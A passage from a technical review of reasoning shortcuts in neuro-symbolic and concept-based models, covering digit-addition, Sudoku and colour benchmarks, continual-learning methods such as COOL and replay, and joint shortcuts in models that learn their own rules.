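| DL2 | 89.3% | 91.3% | 0% | 69.9% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 98.8% | 98.9% | 97.7% | 80.2% | 75.2% |

DL2, an earlier method that turns rules into a training penalty, satisfied the rule on 91.3% of the 6s without recognising any of them. Li and colleagues' method learns, for each image, how much weight to give each way of satisfying the rule, and this led it to recognise nearly all the 6s.

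This is a looser kind of shortcut than confusing pedestrians with red lights. Here the digits are both the concepts and the final output, so an ordinary test with annotated 6s exposes the fault, although a high rule-satisfaction score would have hidden it.

The USPS results also show why accuracy on inputs with a new appearance is a poor test for shortcuts. DeepProbLog and DL2 both recognised none of the 6s in MNIST. On USPS, DeepProbLog lost 62 points of accuracy, while DL2 lost 19, about as many as the method that had learned what a 6 looks like. Even that method recognised only three quarters of the 6s in the new handwriting. A model that Li and colleagues trained with full labels reached 82.1% on USPS, so most of the remaining error probably comes from the handwriting rather than the missing labels.

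Later work casts some doubt on how reliable the remedy is. Takemura and Inoue repeated the test with 10,000 training examples and five passes through the data in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026). Li and colleagues' method recognised none of the 6s. DeepStochLog, which combines neural networks with a probabilistic grammar, recognised 97.7%, and Takemura and Inoue's own method recognised 92.3%. The difference between 97.7% and 0% for Li and colleagues' method may come from the shorter training or from how the two teams implemented it, but either way the method's success seems to depend on details of the set-up.

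### Adding one informative combination

Takemura and Inoue also trained models on MNIST-Half and then added sums to the training set. They measured how many of the digits 0 to 4 each model read correctly.

| Method | Original four sums | With 0 + 2 added | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
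| Semantic Loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

NeurASP, a neuro-symbolic system that reasons with answer set programming, scores 41.1% on the original sums. This is the score expected from the known shortcuts, which classify 0 and 1 correctly and the other three digits incorrectly, because 0s and 1s make up about 41% of the MNIST test images of these five digits.

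Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 rules out every shortcut. The network already has to read 0 as 0, so it must now read 2 as 2, and the readings of 3 and 4 follow from the other sums. NeurASP's score rose to 97.4%, which is good evidence that the missing combination had caused the confusion. However, when Takemura and Inoue wrote the same rules for NeurASP in a more compact form, the score stayed at 41.1% until they added another sum, so removing a shortcut in theory doesn't guarantee that training will find the right concepts.

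Takemura and Inoue conclude that methods like NeurASP and their own resist shortcuts better than the three at the bottom of the table, but the figures don't really support this. A model that fitted even the original four sums would have to read 0 and 1 correctly and score at least 41%. A network would score 19.1% by reading every image as the same digit, such as 0, and DeepProbLog's 0.2% means it misread nearly everything. These models had failed to learn the sums at all, so their low scores aren't evidence of reasoning shortcuts.

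### Failures that are not shortcuts

A model can also have the right concepts on familiar data and still fail on new combinations of them. Suppose pedestrians in the training footage cross only when the light is red. A network that takes the whole scene as input may learn that a green light means there is no pedestrian. This works perfectly on footage with the same pattern, and an audit on that footage would find no confusion between concepts. But the network would miss a pedestrian who crosses when the light is green.

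This is still a shortcut under the definition in Marconato and colleagues' overview, but the cause isn't an ambiguous rule. A network trained with pedestrian annotations on the same footage could make the same mistake, and annotating more of that footage wouldn't help. The developer needs scenes with both pedestrians and green lights, or a network that looks for each object separately.

The formula for predicted failures can help distinguish the two cases. Suppose a network reads each digit correctly 98% of the time on familiar pairs. If it reads each image separately, it should get at least 0.98², or about 96%, of new sums right. If it gets only 70%, the familiar confusions don't explain the 26-point gap, and the network must be reading digits differently in new pairs.

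The reasoning step can fail too. A car that moves to a country where drivers may turn right at a red light needs different rules, even if it recognises red lights well. A learned reasoning step may also work only for problems like those in training. The developer can check this by replacing the predicted concepts with annotated ones and seeing whether the labels are then correct.

| Concepts on familiar inputs | Concepts on new inputs | Labels from annotated concepts | Likely cause of failure |
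|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong in the same way | right | A shortcut learned in training |
| right | wrong | right | An extractor that depends on familiar combinations or appearance |
| right | right | wrong | Rules that no longer apply, or a faulty reasoning step |

Several causes can occur together, so annotating a sample of the failures is safer than inferring the cause from the label score.

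There is also evidence that explicit structure can help on new inputs. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes systems that generalised from short to long multi-digit sums, and from fewer to more disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The review calls for research into how much these gains depend on the rules remaining valid in the new setting.

### Testing whether recognition is enough

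In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) tested the assumption that a model which recognises symbols correctly can also reason with them in new ways. They used images of logic puzzles such as Sudoku, in which no digit may repeat within a row, column or block.

They compared two versions of Logic Tensor Networks. The "grounding-only" version learns to go from the image to the finished puzzle in one step. The iterative version keeps a table of probabilities for the digit in each cell. At each step it adjusts the table to better satisfy the rules, provisionally commits to some digits and continues from there. Its training loss compares the table with the correct solution after every step. Both versions recognised about 95% of the digits they had trained on.

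| What changed | Training puzzles | Test puzzles | One-step version | Iterative version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Clues from 0 to 4 | Clues from 5 to 9 | 8% | 62% |
| Rules | Sudoku | KenKen, which adds arithmetic | 22% | 52% |
| Length of reasoning | Easier puzzles | Hard puzzles | 4% | 36% |

The percentages for new digits come from 50 test puzzles, of which the one-step version solved 4 and the iterative version 31. (Shahid and Rothe give the iterative version an overall accuracy of 51.2%, but its three scores average 50%.)

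They conclude that recognising symbols is necessary for this kind of generalisation but not sufficient. The evidence that it is not sufficient is fairly good, since two models that recognised familiar digits about equally well performed very differently on harder puzzles with the same digits and basic rules. The comparison is not entirely clean, because the versions differ in architecture as well as training objective, and the one-step version was trained on both complete solutions and digit recognition. For KenKen, the iterative version receives the new rules during its step-by-step adjustment, which the one-step version lacks.

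The evidence for "necessary" is much weaker. Shahid and Rothe trained a third model, an iterative version that received the correct symbols instead of images. It scored 0.45 on satisfying the constraints, while the version that worked from images scored 0.76. They suggest that learning from uncertain perception made the reasoning more robust. But because the third model had the correct symbols, its score isn't evidence of what happens when a model's symbols are wrong.

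The test with new digits even seems to be evidence against the claim that a model must recognise digits correctly to generalise. Both versions recognised almost none of the digits from 5 to 9, yet the iterative version solved 62% of the puzzles. Shahid and Rothe explain that it represented the new digits as clearly different from one another but gave them the wrong names. This is enough for the basic Sudoku rule, which only requires the digits to be different, so swapping all the 7s and 8s in a valid grid leaves it valid. KenKen puzzles with sums would expose the error because they depend on the digits' values.

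### When correct concepts are needed

The Sudoku case shows that a model can succeed under a particular new rule without correct concepts. But it needs correct concepts to be reliable under any rule that someone might introduce later. If a network misreads even one concept in a scene, a rule that depends only on that concept will give the wrong label for that scene. Developers who know all the future rules could check the network on just those rules, but that isn't enough if they want to reuse it in other products.

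If a network predicts the correct concepts for a new input, the labels will also be correct, provided the rules still hold for that input and the reasoning step applies them exactly, as DeepProbLog's does. A network that predicts the correct concepts on familiar data may not do so on new data. It will do so on new combinations if it processes each part of the input separately and the parts look the same as before.

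## Learning one task after another

A network that has learned the right concepts can lose them when its developers train it further. Further training is often necessary because a product in use has to handle new rules and new kinds of input. Retraining on all the old data each time may cost too much, and sometimes the old data no longer exist. In continual learning, the network therefore trains on one task at a time, with little or no access to data from earlier tasks.

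### Forgetting and rehearsal

Training changes a network's weights to reduce its error on the current examples. If none of those examples come from an earlier task, training no longer corrects errors on that task, and the network's accuracy on it often collapses. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Freezing the weights would prevent it, but the network could then learn nothing new. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the search for a balance between retaining old tasks and learning new ones as the stability-plasticity dilemma.

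The goal is a low average loss over all the tasks so far. After t tasks, this is

average risk = (1/t) · (loss on task t) + ((t − 1)/t) · (average loss on tasks 1 to t − 1)

The developer can't compute the last part without the old data. The most common remedy is rehearsal, which keeps a small sample of old examples in a replay buffer and mixes them into training on each new task. Experience replay (ER) stores old inputs with their correct labels. Dark experience replay (DER) instead stores the old network's output scores and trains the network to keep reproducing them. These scores contain more information than the label alone, such as which other labels scored highly. DER++ stores both the labels and the scores.

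Other methods don't use a buffer. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) slows changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, and Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the network to match the outputs of its earlier version. All five methods were designed to preserve a network's final answers.

### Why replayed labels don't protect concepts

Suppose a network predicts the colours of two objects, and a rule labels the pair "same" if the predicted colours are equal. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the objects in the first task are all red or grey, and the network learns to recognise both colours. The objects in the second task are all green or blue. The network can now fit both tasks by classifying green as red and blue as grey.

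| Pair of objects | Where it occurs | Network's reading | Predicted label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, red | first task | red, red | same | same |
| red, grey | first task | red, grey | different | different |
| green, green | second task | red, red | same | same |
| green, blue | second task | red, grey | different | different |
| red, green | neither | red, red | same | different |

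Replaying pairs from the first task doesn't help, because the network still labels them correctly. It could swap its readings of red and grey and still label every replayed pair correctly. DER has the same weakness, because its stored scores are for "same" and "different", and the swap would not change them.

The equation that defines a shortcut shows why a bigger replay buffer can't rule shortcuts out. A network that fits both the new labels and the replayed ones has to give the right label for every combination of concepts in any of the tasks, which is the same condition as when training on all the tasks at once. Even perfect rehearsal of labels can therefore do no better than training on the pooled data, and it allows any shortcut that the pooled data allow.

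### A sequence in which the rules are enough

Marconato and colleagues built three benchmarks to separate forgetting from shortcuts. MNAdd-Seq divides MNIST-Addition into nine tasks, each with two of the possible sums. The first task has sums of 0 and 1, the next has 2 and 3, and the last has 16 and 17. Small digits disappear as the sums increase, so the last task contains only the digits 7, 8 and 9.

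This sequence has no shortcuts, because one network reads both digits and every task includes a pair of equal digits. In the last task, the network can only get 8 + 8 = 16 right by reading an 8 correctly. The sum 8 + 9 = 17 then determines the 9, and 7 + 9 = 16 determines the 7. The same reasoning applies to every other task, so a network that misreads digits at the end has either forgotten them or failed to learn them.

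The team compared DeepProbLog, trained without any annotated digits, with a concept-bottleneck model that had annotations for 10% of the examples. When they trained on all nine tasks together, both models got about 96% of the sums and 99% of the digits right. The table shows average accuracy over the nine tasks after training on them in order. The replay methods used a buffer of 1,000 examples.

| Method | DeepProbLog, sums | DeepProbLog, digits | Concept-bottleneck, sums | Concept-bottleneck, digits |
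|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.9% | 6.7% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| EWC | 6.8% | 7.8% | 11.6% | 37.4% |
| LwF | 6.8% | 10.8% | 18.1% | 63.2% |
| ER | 44.3% | 62.0% | 13.3% | 43.5% |
| DER | 68.3% | 81.3% | 18.6% | 53.1% |
| DER++ | 62.2% | 77.1% | 18.2% | 54.1% |

Without protection, both models forgot nearly everything except the last task, judging by the 11% maximum score for a model that remembered only that task. Replay helped DeepProbLog far more than it helped the concept-bottleneck model, even though DeepProbLog had no annotations.

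The main reason is that the concept-bottleneck model can forget how to add as well as how to recognise digits. It has to learn to turn digits into sums, and later tasks overwrite what it learned, whereas DeepProbLog's addition rule never changes. The accuracy figures support this explanation. With DER, the concept-bottleneck model got 53.1% of the digits right, which should give about 28% correct sums if it added reliably, but only 18.6% of its sums were correct. The same calculation for DeepProbLog gives 66%, close to the actual 68.3%.

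### Two sequences with shortcuts

MNAdd-Shortcut has only two tasks. The first contains the four sums of even digits that allow five shortcuts, and the second contains every pair of odd digits. The test on new combinations uses 4,000 unseen pairs, such as an even digit with an odd one. As calculated earlier, a network trained on these tasks that learns any of the five shortcuts gets about 6% of the unseen pairs right. It reads every odd digit correctly and every even digit wrongly, so about half its digits should be right.

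Without annotations, the results are hard to interpret. DER averaged 41% on familiar sums and 8% on new ones, and its scores varied so much between runs that some networks had probably failed to learn the sums at all. No method exceeded 13% on new pairs.

The results are much clearer when 1% of the examples in each task have annotated digits. The three replay methods then got 70% to 77% of the familiar sums right, but only 49% of the digits and 6% to 8% of the new sums. The figures for digits and new sums are almost exactly what a model using the shortcuts would be expected to get. Annotating 10% of the examples raised accuracy on familiar sums, to 82% for DER++, but accuracy on new sums was still only 5% to 7%.

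Annotations made little difference because the even digits have them only during the first task. In the second, the new annotations are all for odd digits, and the even digits return only in replayed pairs labelled with their sums, so the network can change how it classifies them.

According to Marconato and colleagues, the change is often the shift of five from the earlier table. A handwritten 4 looks rather like a 9, and once the network reads 4 as 9, the four sums force the rest of the shift. This turns every even digit into an odd one while the network is learning to recognise odd digits.

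The remaining benchmark, CLE4EVR, uses rendered images of two objects, which the model must classify as having the same colour, the same shape, both or neither. Each of its five tasks has two colours and two shapes that appear in no other task. For example, the first has red and grey spheres and cubes, and the last has orange and pink diamonds and star prisms. Each task has about 1,100 training images, and the buffer holds 250.

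Many wrong readings of the colours fit this sequence. The network can read each colour as any of the ten, and each task only requires it to read two colours differently, which it can do in 10 × 9 = 90 ways. Over five tasks, that makes 90⁵, or about 5.9 billion, possible readings. Only one is correct, and only about 0.06% distinguish all ten colours.

Without annotations, the replay methods had high label accuracy after the last task, at 78% to 86%, but they identified only 8% to 11% of the colours and shapes correctly, about the same as guessing among ten values. On new combinations, their label accuracy was 23% to 28%.

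That last range suggests that the networks reused the same few values across tasks, as in the example with red and grey. Every image in this test shows two objects that differ in both colour and shape. A network that picked its readings at random from all ten values would usually keep objects from different tasks apart and score about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, whereas one that used the same two colours and the same two shapes for every task would score about ½ × ½ = 25%.

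Annotating 1% of the images raised concept accuracy under ordinary replay to about 20%. A network would score that if it correctly read the colours and shapes of only one task in five, probably the last. Marconato and colleagues summarise the results of ordinary replay with annotations as 10% to 30% on new combinations, but their full results are 5% to 8% for digits and 23% to 32% for objects.

### Rehearsing the concepts

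The team's own method, COOL (short for "concept-level continual learning"), rehearses the concepts as well as the labels. It works as follows:

1. The developer annotates the concepts in a few examples from each task, and the training loss includes the network's error on them.
2. The buffer stores a sample of examples with their labels and the probabilities that the network gave to each concept value. The developer also keeps the rules of the old tasks.
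3. During later tasks, a penalty discourages the network from departing from the stored probabilities, while ordinary replay continues on the labels.

The added loss is an average over the replayed examples:

L = average of [ α · KL(p(c | x) ‖ q(c)) − β · log p(y | x) ]

Here q(c) is the stored concept distribution, p(c | x) is the current one, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and y is the old label. The weights α and β determine how much the concepts and the labels count.

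Suppose, for example, that the network gave each red object a 90% chance of being red and a 10% chance of being grey. For a pair of red objects, the probability of "same" is then 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If later training swaps the two colours, so that red objects get 10% for red and 90% for grey, the probability of "same" is still 0.82. Ordinary replay doesn't detect the change, but the divergence term rises from 0 to about 1.76 for each object.

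Marconato and colleagues also proved that stable concepts protect old tasks. After t tasks, the average risk is at most

(1/t) · L_new + ((t − 1)/t) · [ L_old + γ · D ]

L_new is the loss on the current task, and L_old is the previous network's average loss on the old tasks. D measures concept drift as the sum of the absolute changes in concept probabilities over all the old examples. The proof uses the fact that a label's probability is a sum over combinations of concepts, so it can't change by more than the total change in the probabilities of those combinations. The KL penalty limits D indirectly, because the squared drift on any example is at most twice the divergence.

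The factor γ is finite but can be very large. It is inversely proportional to the lowest probability that either the old or new network gives to any correct label, so a single badly predicted example can make the bound useless as a numerical guarantee. The bound also includes drift on every old example, while COOL penalises drift only on those in the buffer.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem doesn't require the old concepts to be right. If the previous network had a shortcut, keeping its concepts stable preserves the labels on old tasks and the shortcut too. COOL therefore depends on its annotations, as the results show:

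| Benchmark | Annotated examples | Labels, DER | Labels, COOL | Concepts, DER | Concepts, COOL | New combinations, DER | New combinations, COOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-Shortcut | none | 41% | 39% | 20% | 24% | 8% | 5% |
| MNAdd-Shortcut | 1% | 76% | 68% | 49% | 78% | 7% | 53% |
| MNAdd-Shortcut | 10% | 78% | 71% | 50% | 80% | 7% | 57% |
| CLE4EVR | none | 78% | 71% | 8% | 9% | 28% | 26% |
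| CLE4EVR | 1% | 73% | 83% | 19% | 86% | 25% | 91% |
| CLE4EVR | 10% | 75% | 85% | 19% | 88% | 26% | 92% |

Without annotations, COOL was no better than DER. With them, it beat DER on new combinations by about 40 points for digits and 60 for objects, according to Marconato and colleagues. The gaps in the table are slightly larger. Annotating 10% of the examples worked only a little better than annotating 1%.

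On MNAdd-Shortcut, COOL had lower label accuracy than DER on familiar data. With 10% of examples annotated, DER++ got 82% of familiar sums right and COOL got 71%, so a developer who looked only at those sums would have chosen DER++. But on new sums, DER++ got 5% right and COOL got 57%, though COOL was still far from solving the problem.

COOL helped less where the rules already determined the concepts. On MNAdd-Seq without annotations, DeepProbLog's accuracy on sums was 71.9% with COOL and 68.3% with DER, and its accuracy on digits was 84.5% and 81.3%. These differences are within the variation between runs. The difference was larger for forward transfer, which measures how much better the model does on the next task, before training on it, than a network with random weights. COOL scored 83 points and DER 45, though DER's score varied widely between runs.

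COOL takes about as long to run as DER and uses little more memory. On MNAdd-Seq, an epoch took 0.476 seconds with COOL and 0.475 with DER, and the stored probabilities added well under 1% to the memory that DER used, because the images take up nearly all of it.

### How far the results carry over

The evidence that replaying labels can fail is strong, because this failure follows from the definition of a shortcut and the measured scores closely match those expected from the shortcuts. The evidence for COOL as a practical remedy is weaker. It comes from one team's experiments on digits and rendered objects, in sequences of two, five and nine tasks. Marconato and colleagues define the problem to allow changes in the rules, and the theorem covers that case, but the experiments kept the rules fixed within each sequence and tested only changes in the data.

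A model could get every image right in CLE4EVR's test on new combinations without learning the correct concepts, either by always answering that the objects differ or by telling all ten colours apart but giving them the wrong names. COOL's score on this test could not rule out either explanation alone, but its concept accuracy of 86% to 88% rules out both.

The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, which is to keep the annotated examples in the buffer and replay them with their annotations. They would easily fit, since annotating 1% of the examples came to about 30 per task for MNAdd-Shortcut and 12 for CLE4EVR. (The first number seems low, as 1% of the training set would be closer to 50 per task.) Without this baseline, it is unclear how much of COOL's advantage comes from the stored probabilities and how much from rehearsing concepts in any form.

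It is also easier to work with few annotations when every concept is common. People are so rare in BDD-OIA that thirty randomly chosen frames would have only about a 19% chance of including a person. A developer would have to select frames deliberately, and do so again whenever a later task introduced a new concept.

Finally, COOL assumes that concepts keep their meanings. This is reasonable for digits, but an organisation may redefine a category such as "vulnerable road user" to include people on electric scooters. COOL would then penalise the network for learning the new definition until the developer corrected the stored probabilities. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) studies such changes, including a case where a definition is replaced and later restored. Ordinary fine-tuning lost the most accuracy between the first and second use of the original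 definition. Replay and LwF lost less, and the paper's method, SemReWrite, lost the least.

### Work since 2023

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the COOL experiments, and little work has followed up on shortcuts in task sequences. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues still cite their 2023 paper when they name continual learning as an area where badly learned concepts cause harm.

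Most later neuro-symbolic research on continual learning deals with other questions. Lorello, Manginas and colleagues (2025) present *LTLZinc*, a generator of task sequences in which a temporal rule determines when each class appears. In one sequence, the digit 0 occurs in only one of ten episodes. They used the rule to reserve parts of the replay buffer for different phases of the sequence, and on MNIST the best methods with this knowledge clearly outperformed those without it. But they trained their networks directly on the class of each image, so the experiments measure forgetting and can't reveal a reasoning shortcut.

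In MNAdd-Shortcut, the missing pairs matter more than the order of the data, although Lorello and colleagues also describe it as a case where order makes shortcuts much more likely. Marconato and colleagues often found the same shortcut when they trained on both tasks at once, and adding mixed pairs such as 0 + 1 would remove it in any order. Order becomes important once there are annotations, because annotations from an early task are no longer used when the later task begins.

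*Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) describes a system that learns a new visual concept from one or a few images, each with a sentence that refers to the object, and from further sentences that relate the concept to familiar ones. The network therefore doesn't have to infer the concept's meaning from final answers alone. The sentences are a form of annotation, although they may be easier to collect than labels for every concept. *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) belongs to a separate line of work on concept-bottleneck models that have to learn new classes without storing old examples, a restriction that would rule out COOL's buffer.

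An experiment outside neuro-symbolic AI suggests that early shortcuts can be hard to undo. In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) trained two language-model architectures from scratch on three puzzles with the same structure but different symbols. In each puzzle, the model had to work out a chain of values, each depending on the one before. BERT, which has separate weights in each layer, solved chains of the length it had trained on but performed at chance on longer ones. ALBERT, which reuses one set of weights in every layer, also solved longer chains and learned later puzzles faster.

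Both models forgot the earlier puzzles almost completely, since Redman and colleagues gave them no old examples to replay. Both also failed a harder version that required combining what they had learned from different puzzles. Training on data that gradually mixed the puzzles fixed this failure for ALBERT but not for BERT. Redman and colleagues attribute BERT's continued failure to a shortcut entrenched during the initial training. The result may not apply to shortcuts that misname concepts, because the ones they studied are methods that fail on longer chains. If it does, a developer would do better to use annotations on the first task than to wait until a later one exposes the fault.

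Recent studies of larger systems report less forgetting, as measured by task success. In *NeSyPr* (2025), agents in simulated homes later failed almost none of the tasks they had previously solved. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) trained models with 4 and 7 billion parameters on sequences of reasoning tasks with automatically checked answers, and found only modest forgetting. Replaying old prompts with new responses from the current model raised average performance to the level reached by training on all the tasks together. Neither result shows whether the concepts behind the answers kept their meanings, because in CLE4EVR the replay methods also retained most of their label accuracy while getting about nine in ten concepts wrong.

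## Models that learn their own rules, and pretrained models

In the experiments so far, people usually wrote the rules in advance. For many tasks nobody can do that, so the model has to learn the rules from the same examples it uses to learn the concepts. Concept-based models have a concept extractor and an inference layer, like neuro-symbolic predictors, but learn both. The concept-bottleneck models in the earlier experiments are one example. The inference layer is usually simple, often a weighted sum, so that people can see which concepts led to an answer. Some neuro-symbolic models also learn their rules, for example as a table with one label for each combination of concepts.

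Fixed rules limit which mistakes can go unnoticed. If a driving model reported a green light whenever it saw a pedestrian, the fixed rule would make it drive on, and training would correct the error. A model that learns its own rules could report a green light for every pedestrian and every red light, learn to stop whenever it reported one, and still get every action right.

### Wrong concepts with wrong rules

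In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025), Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut. In their main example, a model has to decide whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The training pairs include every combination of odd and even except an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can then reduce each digit to 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, and subtract the second from the first.

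| Pair | In training | Network's reading | First minus second | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2 | yes | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 (even) |
| 7, 5 | yes | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 (even) |
| 7, 2 | yes | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 (odd) |
| 2, 7 | no | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 (odd) |

The model has the wrong concepts and the wrong operation, but it makes no errors until an even digit comes first.

To define this, let β* be the correct rule and β the one the model has learned. The concept remapping α still takes the true concepts to the predicted ones. The model fits the labels perfectly if

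β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the support.

A model has a joint reasoning shortcut if it fits the labels as well as any model can, but α and β differ from the true concepts and the correct rule by more than their names.

The definition also covers models that learn the right concepts but the wrong rule. Suppose every pedestrian in the training footage is on a zebra crossing. A network may recognise pedestrians and crossings perfectly, yet its inference layer can learn to stop for the crossing instead of the person. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that annotating the concepts doesn't prevent this when they are strongly correlated.

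### Renaming that does no harm

When nobody supplies the rules or annotates the concepts, the network's outputs have no names. It doesn't matter whether the network uses output 0 or output 7 for images of a 4, as long as the inference layer uses the same code. One of the concept-bottleneck models that Bortolotti and colleagues trained on MNIST-Addition learned a table of sums from which its code can be worked out:

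| Network's output | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit it stands for | 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

The table gives 7 for the outputs 0 and 1, which is correct because they stand for 4 and 3. If each output is replaced by the number it stands for, the table becomes an ordinary addition table.

Bortolotti and colleagues say a model has the intended semantics if α only reorders the concepts and reversibly renames each one's values, and β undoes both changes before applying the correct rule. They prove that such a model gives the right label for every combination of concepts, including those missing from training.

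In the earlier XOR example, flipping both bits was a shortcut because the rules gave each bit a fixed meaning, but in a model that learns its own rules, the flip only swaps the names of the two bit values.

The renaming is harmless only if somebody works out which output stands for which value before reusing the network. A developer who attached a hand-written multiplication rule to the outputs above would get 0 for a 4 and a 3. The usual solution is to annotate some examples and find the one-to-one matching between outputs and true values that gives the highest correlation. Marconato and colleagues warn that this fails if the network has merged concepts, because renaming the outputs can't separate them.

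In a reinforcement-learning study by Umili and colleagues (2024), an agent has to reach a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door. Because it needs both objects, the agent may mistake each for the other without harming its performance. The same mistake can do harm if the agent moves to a task where the two objects have different roles.

### How many joint shortcuts there are

Joint shortcuts can be counted much like ordinary ones, by finding all pairs of α and β that fit the training labels and subtracting the harmless renamings. Bortolotti and colleagues did this for the odd-or-even task with complete data and one network reading both digits. Most of their larger counts are approximate.

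| Number of different digits | Shortcuts, rule supplied | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused table entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 4 | 63 | 111,000 | 127 |
| 6 | 2,980 | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 17,400 |
| 8 | 262,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 million |

(The paper's text describes the second row as digits from 0 to 4, but the counts match the four digits from 0 to 3.)

The last column is a fairer comparison than the enormous numbers in the third column, which the paper emphasises. If a network only outputs 0 and 1, the learned table can contain anything for the outputs 2 and 3 without affecting any prediction, but the third column counts each of these possibilities separately. Excluding these duplicates, learning the rule makes almost no difference to the number of shortcuts for three digits and multiplies it by about 16 for eight digits.

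As in the theorem for fixed rules, if the count is zero and the same assumptions hold, including extremality, every model that maximises the likelihood has the right concepts and the right rule, up to renaming.

MNIST-Addition meets this condition if one network processes each digit separately and all 100 pairs occur in training. If the network used the same output for 3s and 4s, it would give 3 + 0 and 4 + 0 the same label, and one of them would be wrong. Each digit therefore needs its own output, and the training pairs determine every entry in the table. This argument does not hold for the odd-or-even task, where a 3 can replace a 1 in any pair without changing the label.

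The condition is very demanding. If the training data lacks even one combination of concepts and the model can learn any table, the model can predict every concept correctly and still give that combination the wrong label, so the count is not zero. The theorem can therefore guarantee an unrestricted learned rule only when the training data includes every combination, which leaves no new ones to test. BDD-OIA has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which allow about 2.1 million combinations, but only about 16,000 training frames. A guarantee for a task of that size would have to restrict the rules the model can learn.

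### What trained models learned

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several models on both digit tasks with complete data, using only the labels. They gave DeepProbLog the correct rule, while the other models had to learn it. Deep Symbolic Learning uses fuzzy logic to learn a table of rules, and the team also built a version that uses probabilities. A self-explaining neural network (SENN) weights its concepts differently for each input and learns to reconstruct the image from those concepts. The scores are mean F1 over five runs, in per cent, after matching the outputs to the true digits.

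| Model | Sum, label | Sum, digits | Odd or even, label | Odd or even, digits | Odd or even, collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rule supplied | 98 | 99 | 99 | 43 | 0.36 |
| Concept-bottleneck | 98 | 99 | 90 | 9 | 0.66 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 96 | 98 | 94 | 7 | 0.80 |
| Probabilistic version | 91 | 92 | 99 | 7 | 0.80 |
| SENN | 97 | 80 | 99 | 49 | 0.01 |

On sums, most of these models learned both the digits and addition from the answers alone, as one would expect from the theorem.

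On the odd-or-even task, a collapse of 0.80 means the network used only two of its ten outputs. If one stands for all the odd digits and the other for all the even ones, the best matching of outputs to digits gets two of the ten digits right, for an F1 of about 7%. Both table-learning models got this score. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the collapse to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple solutions.

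This shortcut causes no errors on the task itself, since the task only requires knowing whether each digit is odd or even. It matters if somebody wants to reuse the digits or believes an explanation that names them. The paper also reports that the learned rules scored about 50% or less when given the true digits. That figure is easy to misread because much of the test covers table entries for outputs the network never uses. One of the concept-bottleneck models used only two outputs, and its learned table was correct for both.

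Supplying the rule helped with the digits, though not enough, and made less difference on more complex images. In a task with rendered scenes of two to four objects, both models had a label F1 of 99%, but concept F1 was 19% for the concept-bottleneck model and 25% for DeepProbLog. On BDD-OIA, their concept scores were 43% and 44% respectively.

### When an even digit comes first

The team also trained the concept-bottleneck model on the version of the task without even-odd pairs and tested it on the 25 omitted pairs. They varied whether the model received annotated digits, annotated rules, or both. To annotate a rule, they gave the inference layer the true digits and the correct label.

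| Annotations | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1% |
| Rules | 99% | 1% |
| Digits | 97% | 40% |
| Digits and rules | 97% | 97% |

Every new pair has an odd sum, so a score of 1% means the model answered "even" almost every time. It had probably learned that a sum is odd only when an odd digit comes first, which is true of all the training pairs.

Annotated digits alone were not enough because of how the inference layer works. It has weights for combinations of two digits, and training never shows it a 2 followed by a 7. Even if the network recognises both digits, the layer has learned little or nothing about what to do with them. With both kinds of annotation the model did well, but the rule annotations probably included the missing pairs, in which case the developers had given it the answers. (Bortolotti and colleagues say the rule was still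 wrong, because it scored only 69% on these pairs. That is hard to reconcile with 97% of the labels. If they averaged F1 over both labels, one mistake among the 25 pairs would cut the score to about 49%.)

A model given the correct rule would have avoided this failure even if it misidentified the digits. The training pairs force such a model to either preserve the parity of every digit or reverse it for all of them, and in both cases it also gets the even-odd pairs right. For this kind of distribution change, knowing the rule can matter more than having the right concepts.

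### Plain networks and CLIP in 2024

An ordinary neural network has no separate concepts or rules, so the definition of a joint shortcut doesn't apply to it directly. Researchers can still ask whether its internal activations distinguish the concepts that people care about.

Bortolotti and colleagues found in the 2024 rsbench experiments that CLIP lost the least accuracy under the ambulance rule and the plain network lost the most. They ran every image once through a version of CLIP called ViT-B/32, saved the resulting numbers and trained a small classifier on them. They did not change CLIP itself, so the experiment doesn't show how fine-tuning would affect it.

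The concept scores are weak evidence of what either network had learned. After training a linear classifier for a concept, TCAV checks whether making the concept stronger in the network's activations would raise the network's output. A network could recognise green lights perfectly and still fail this check if green lights lower its output for "stop".

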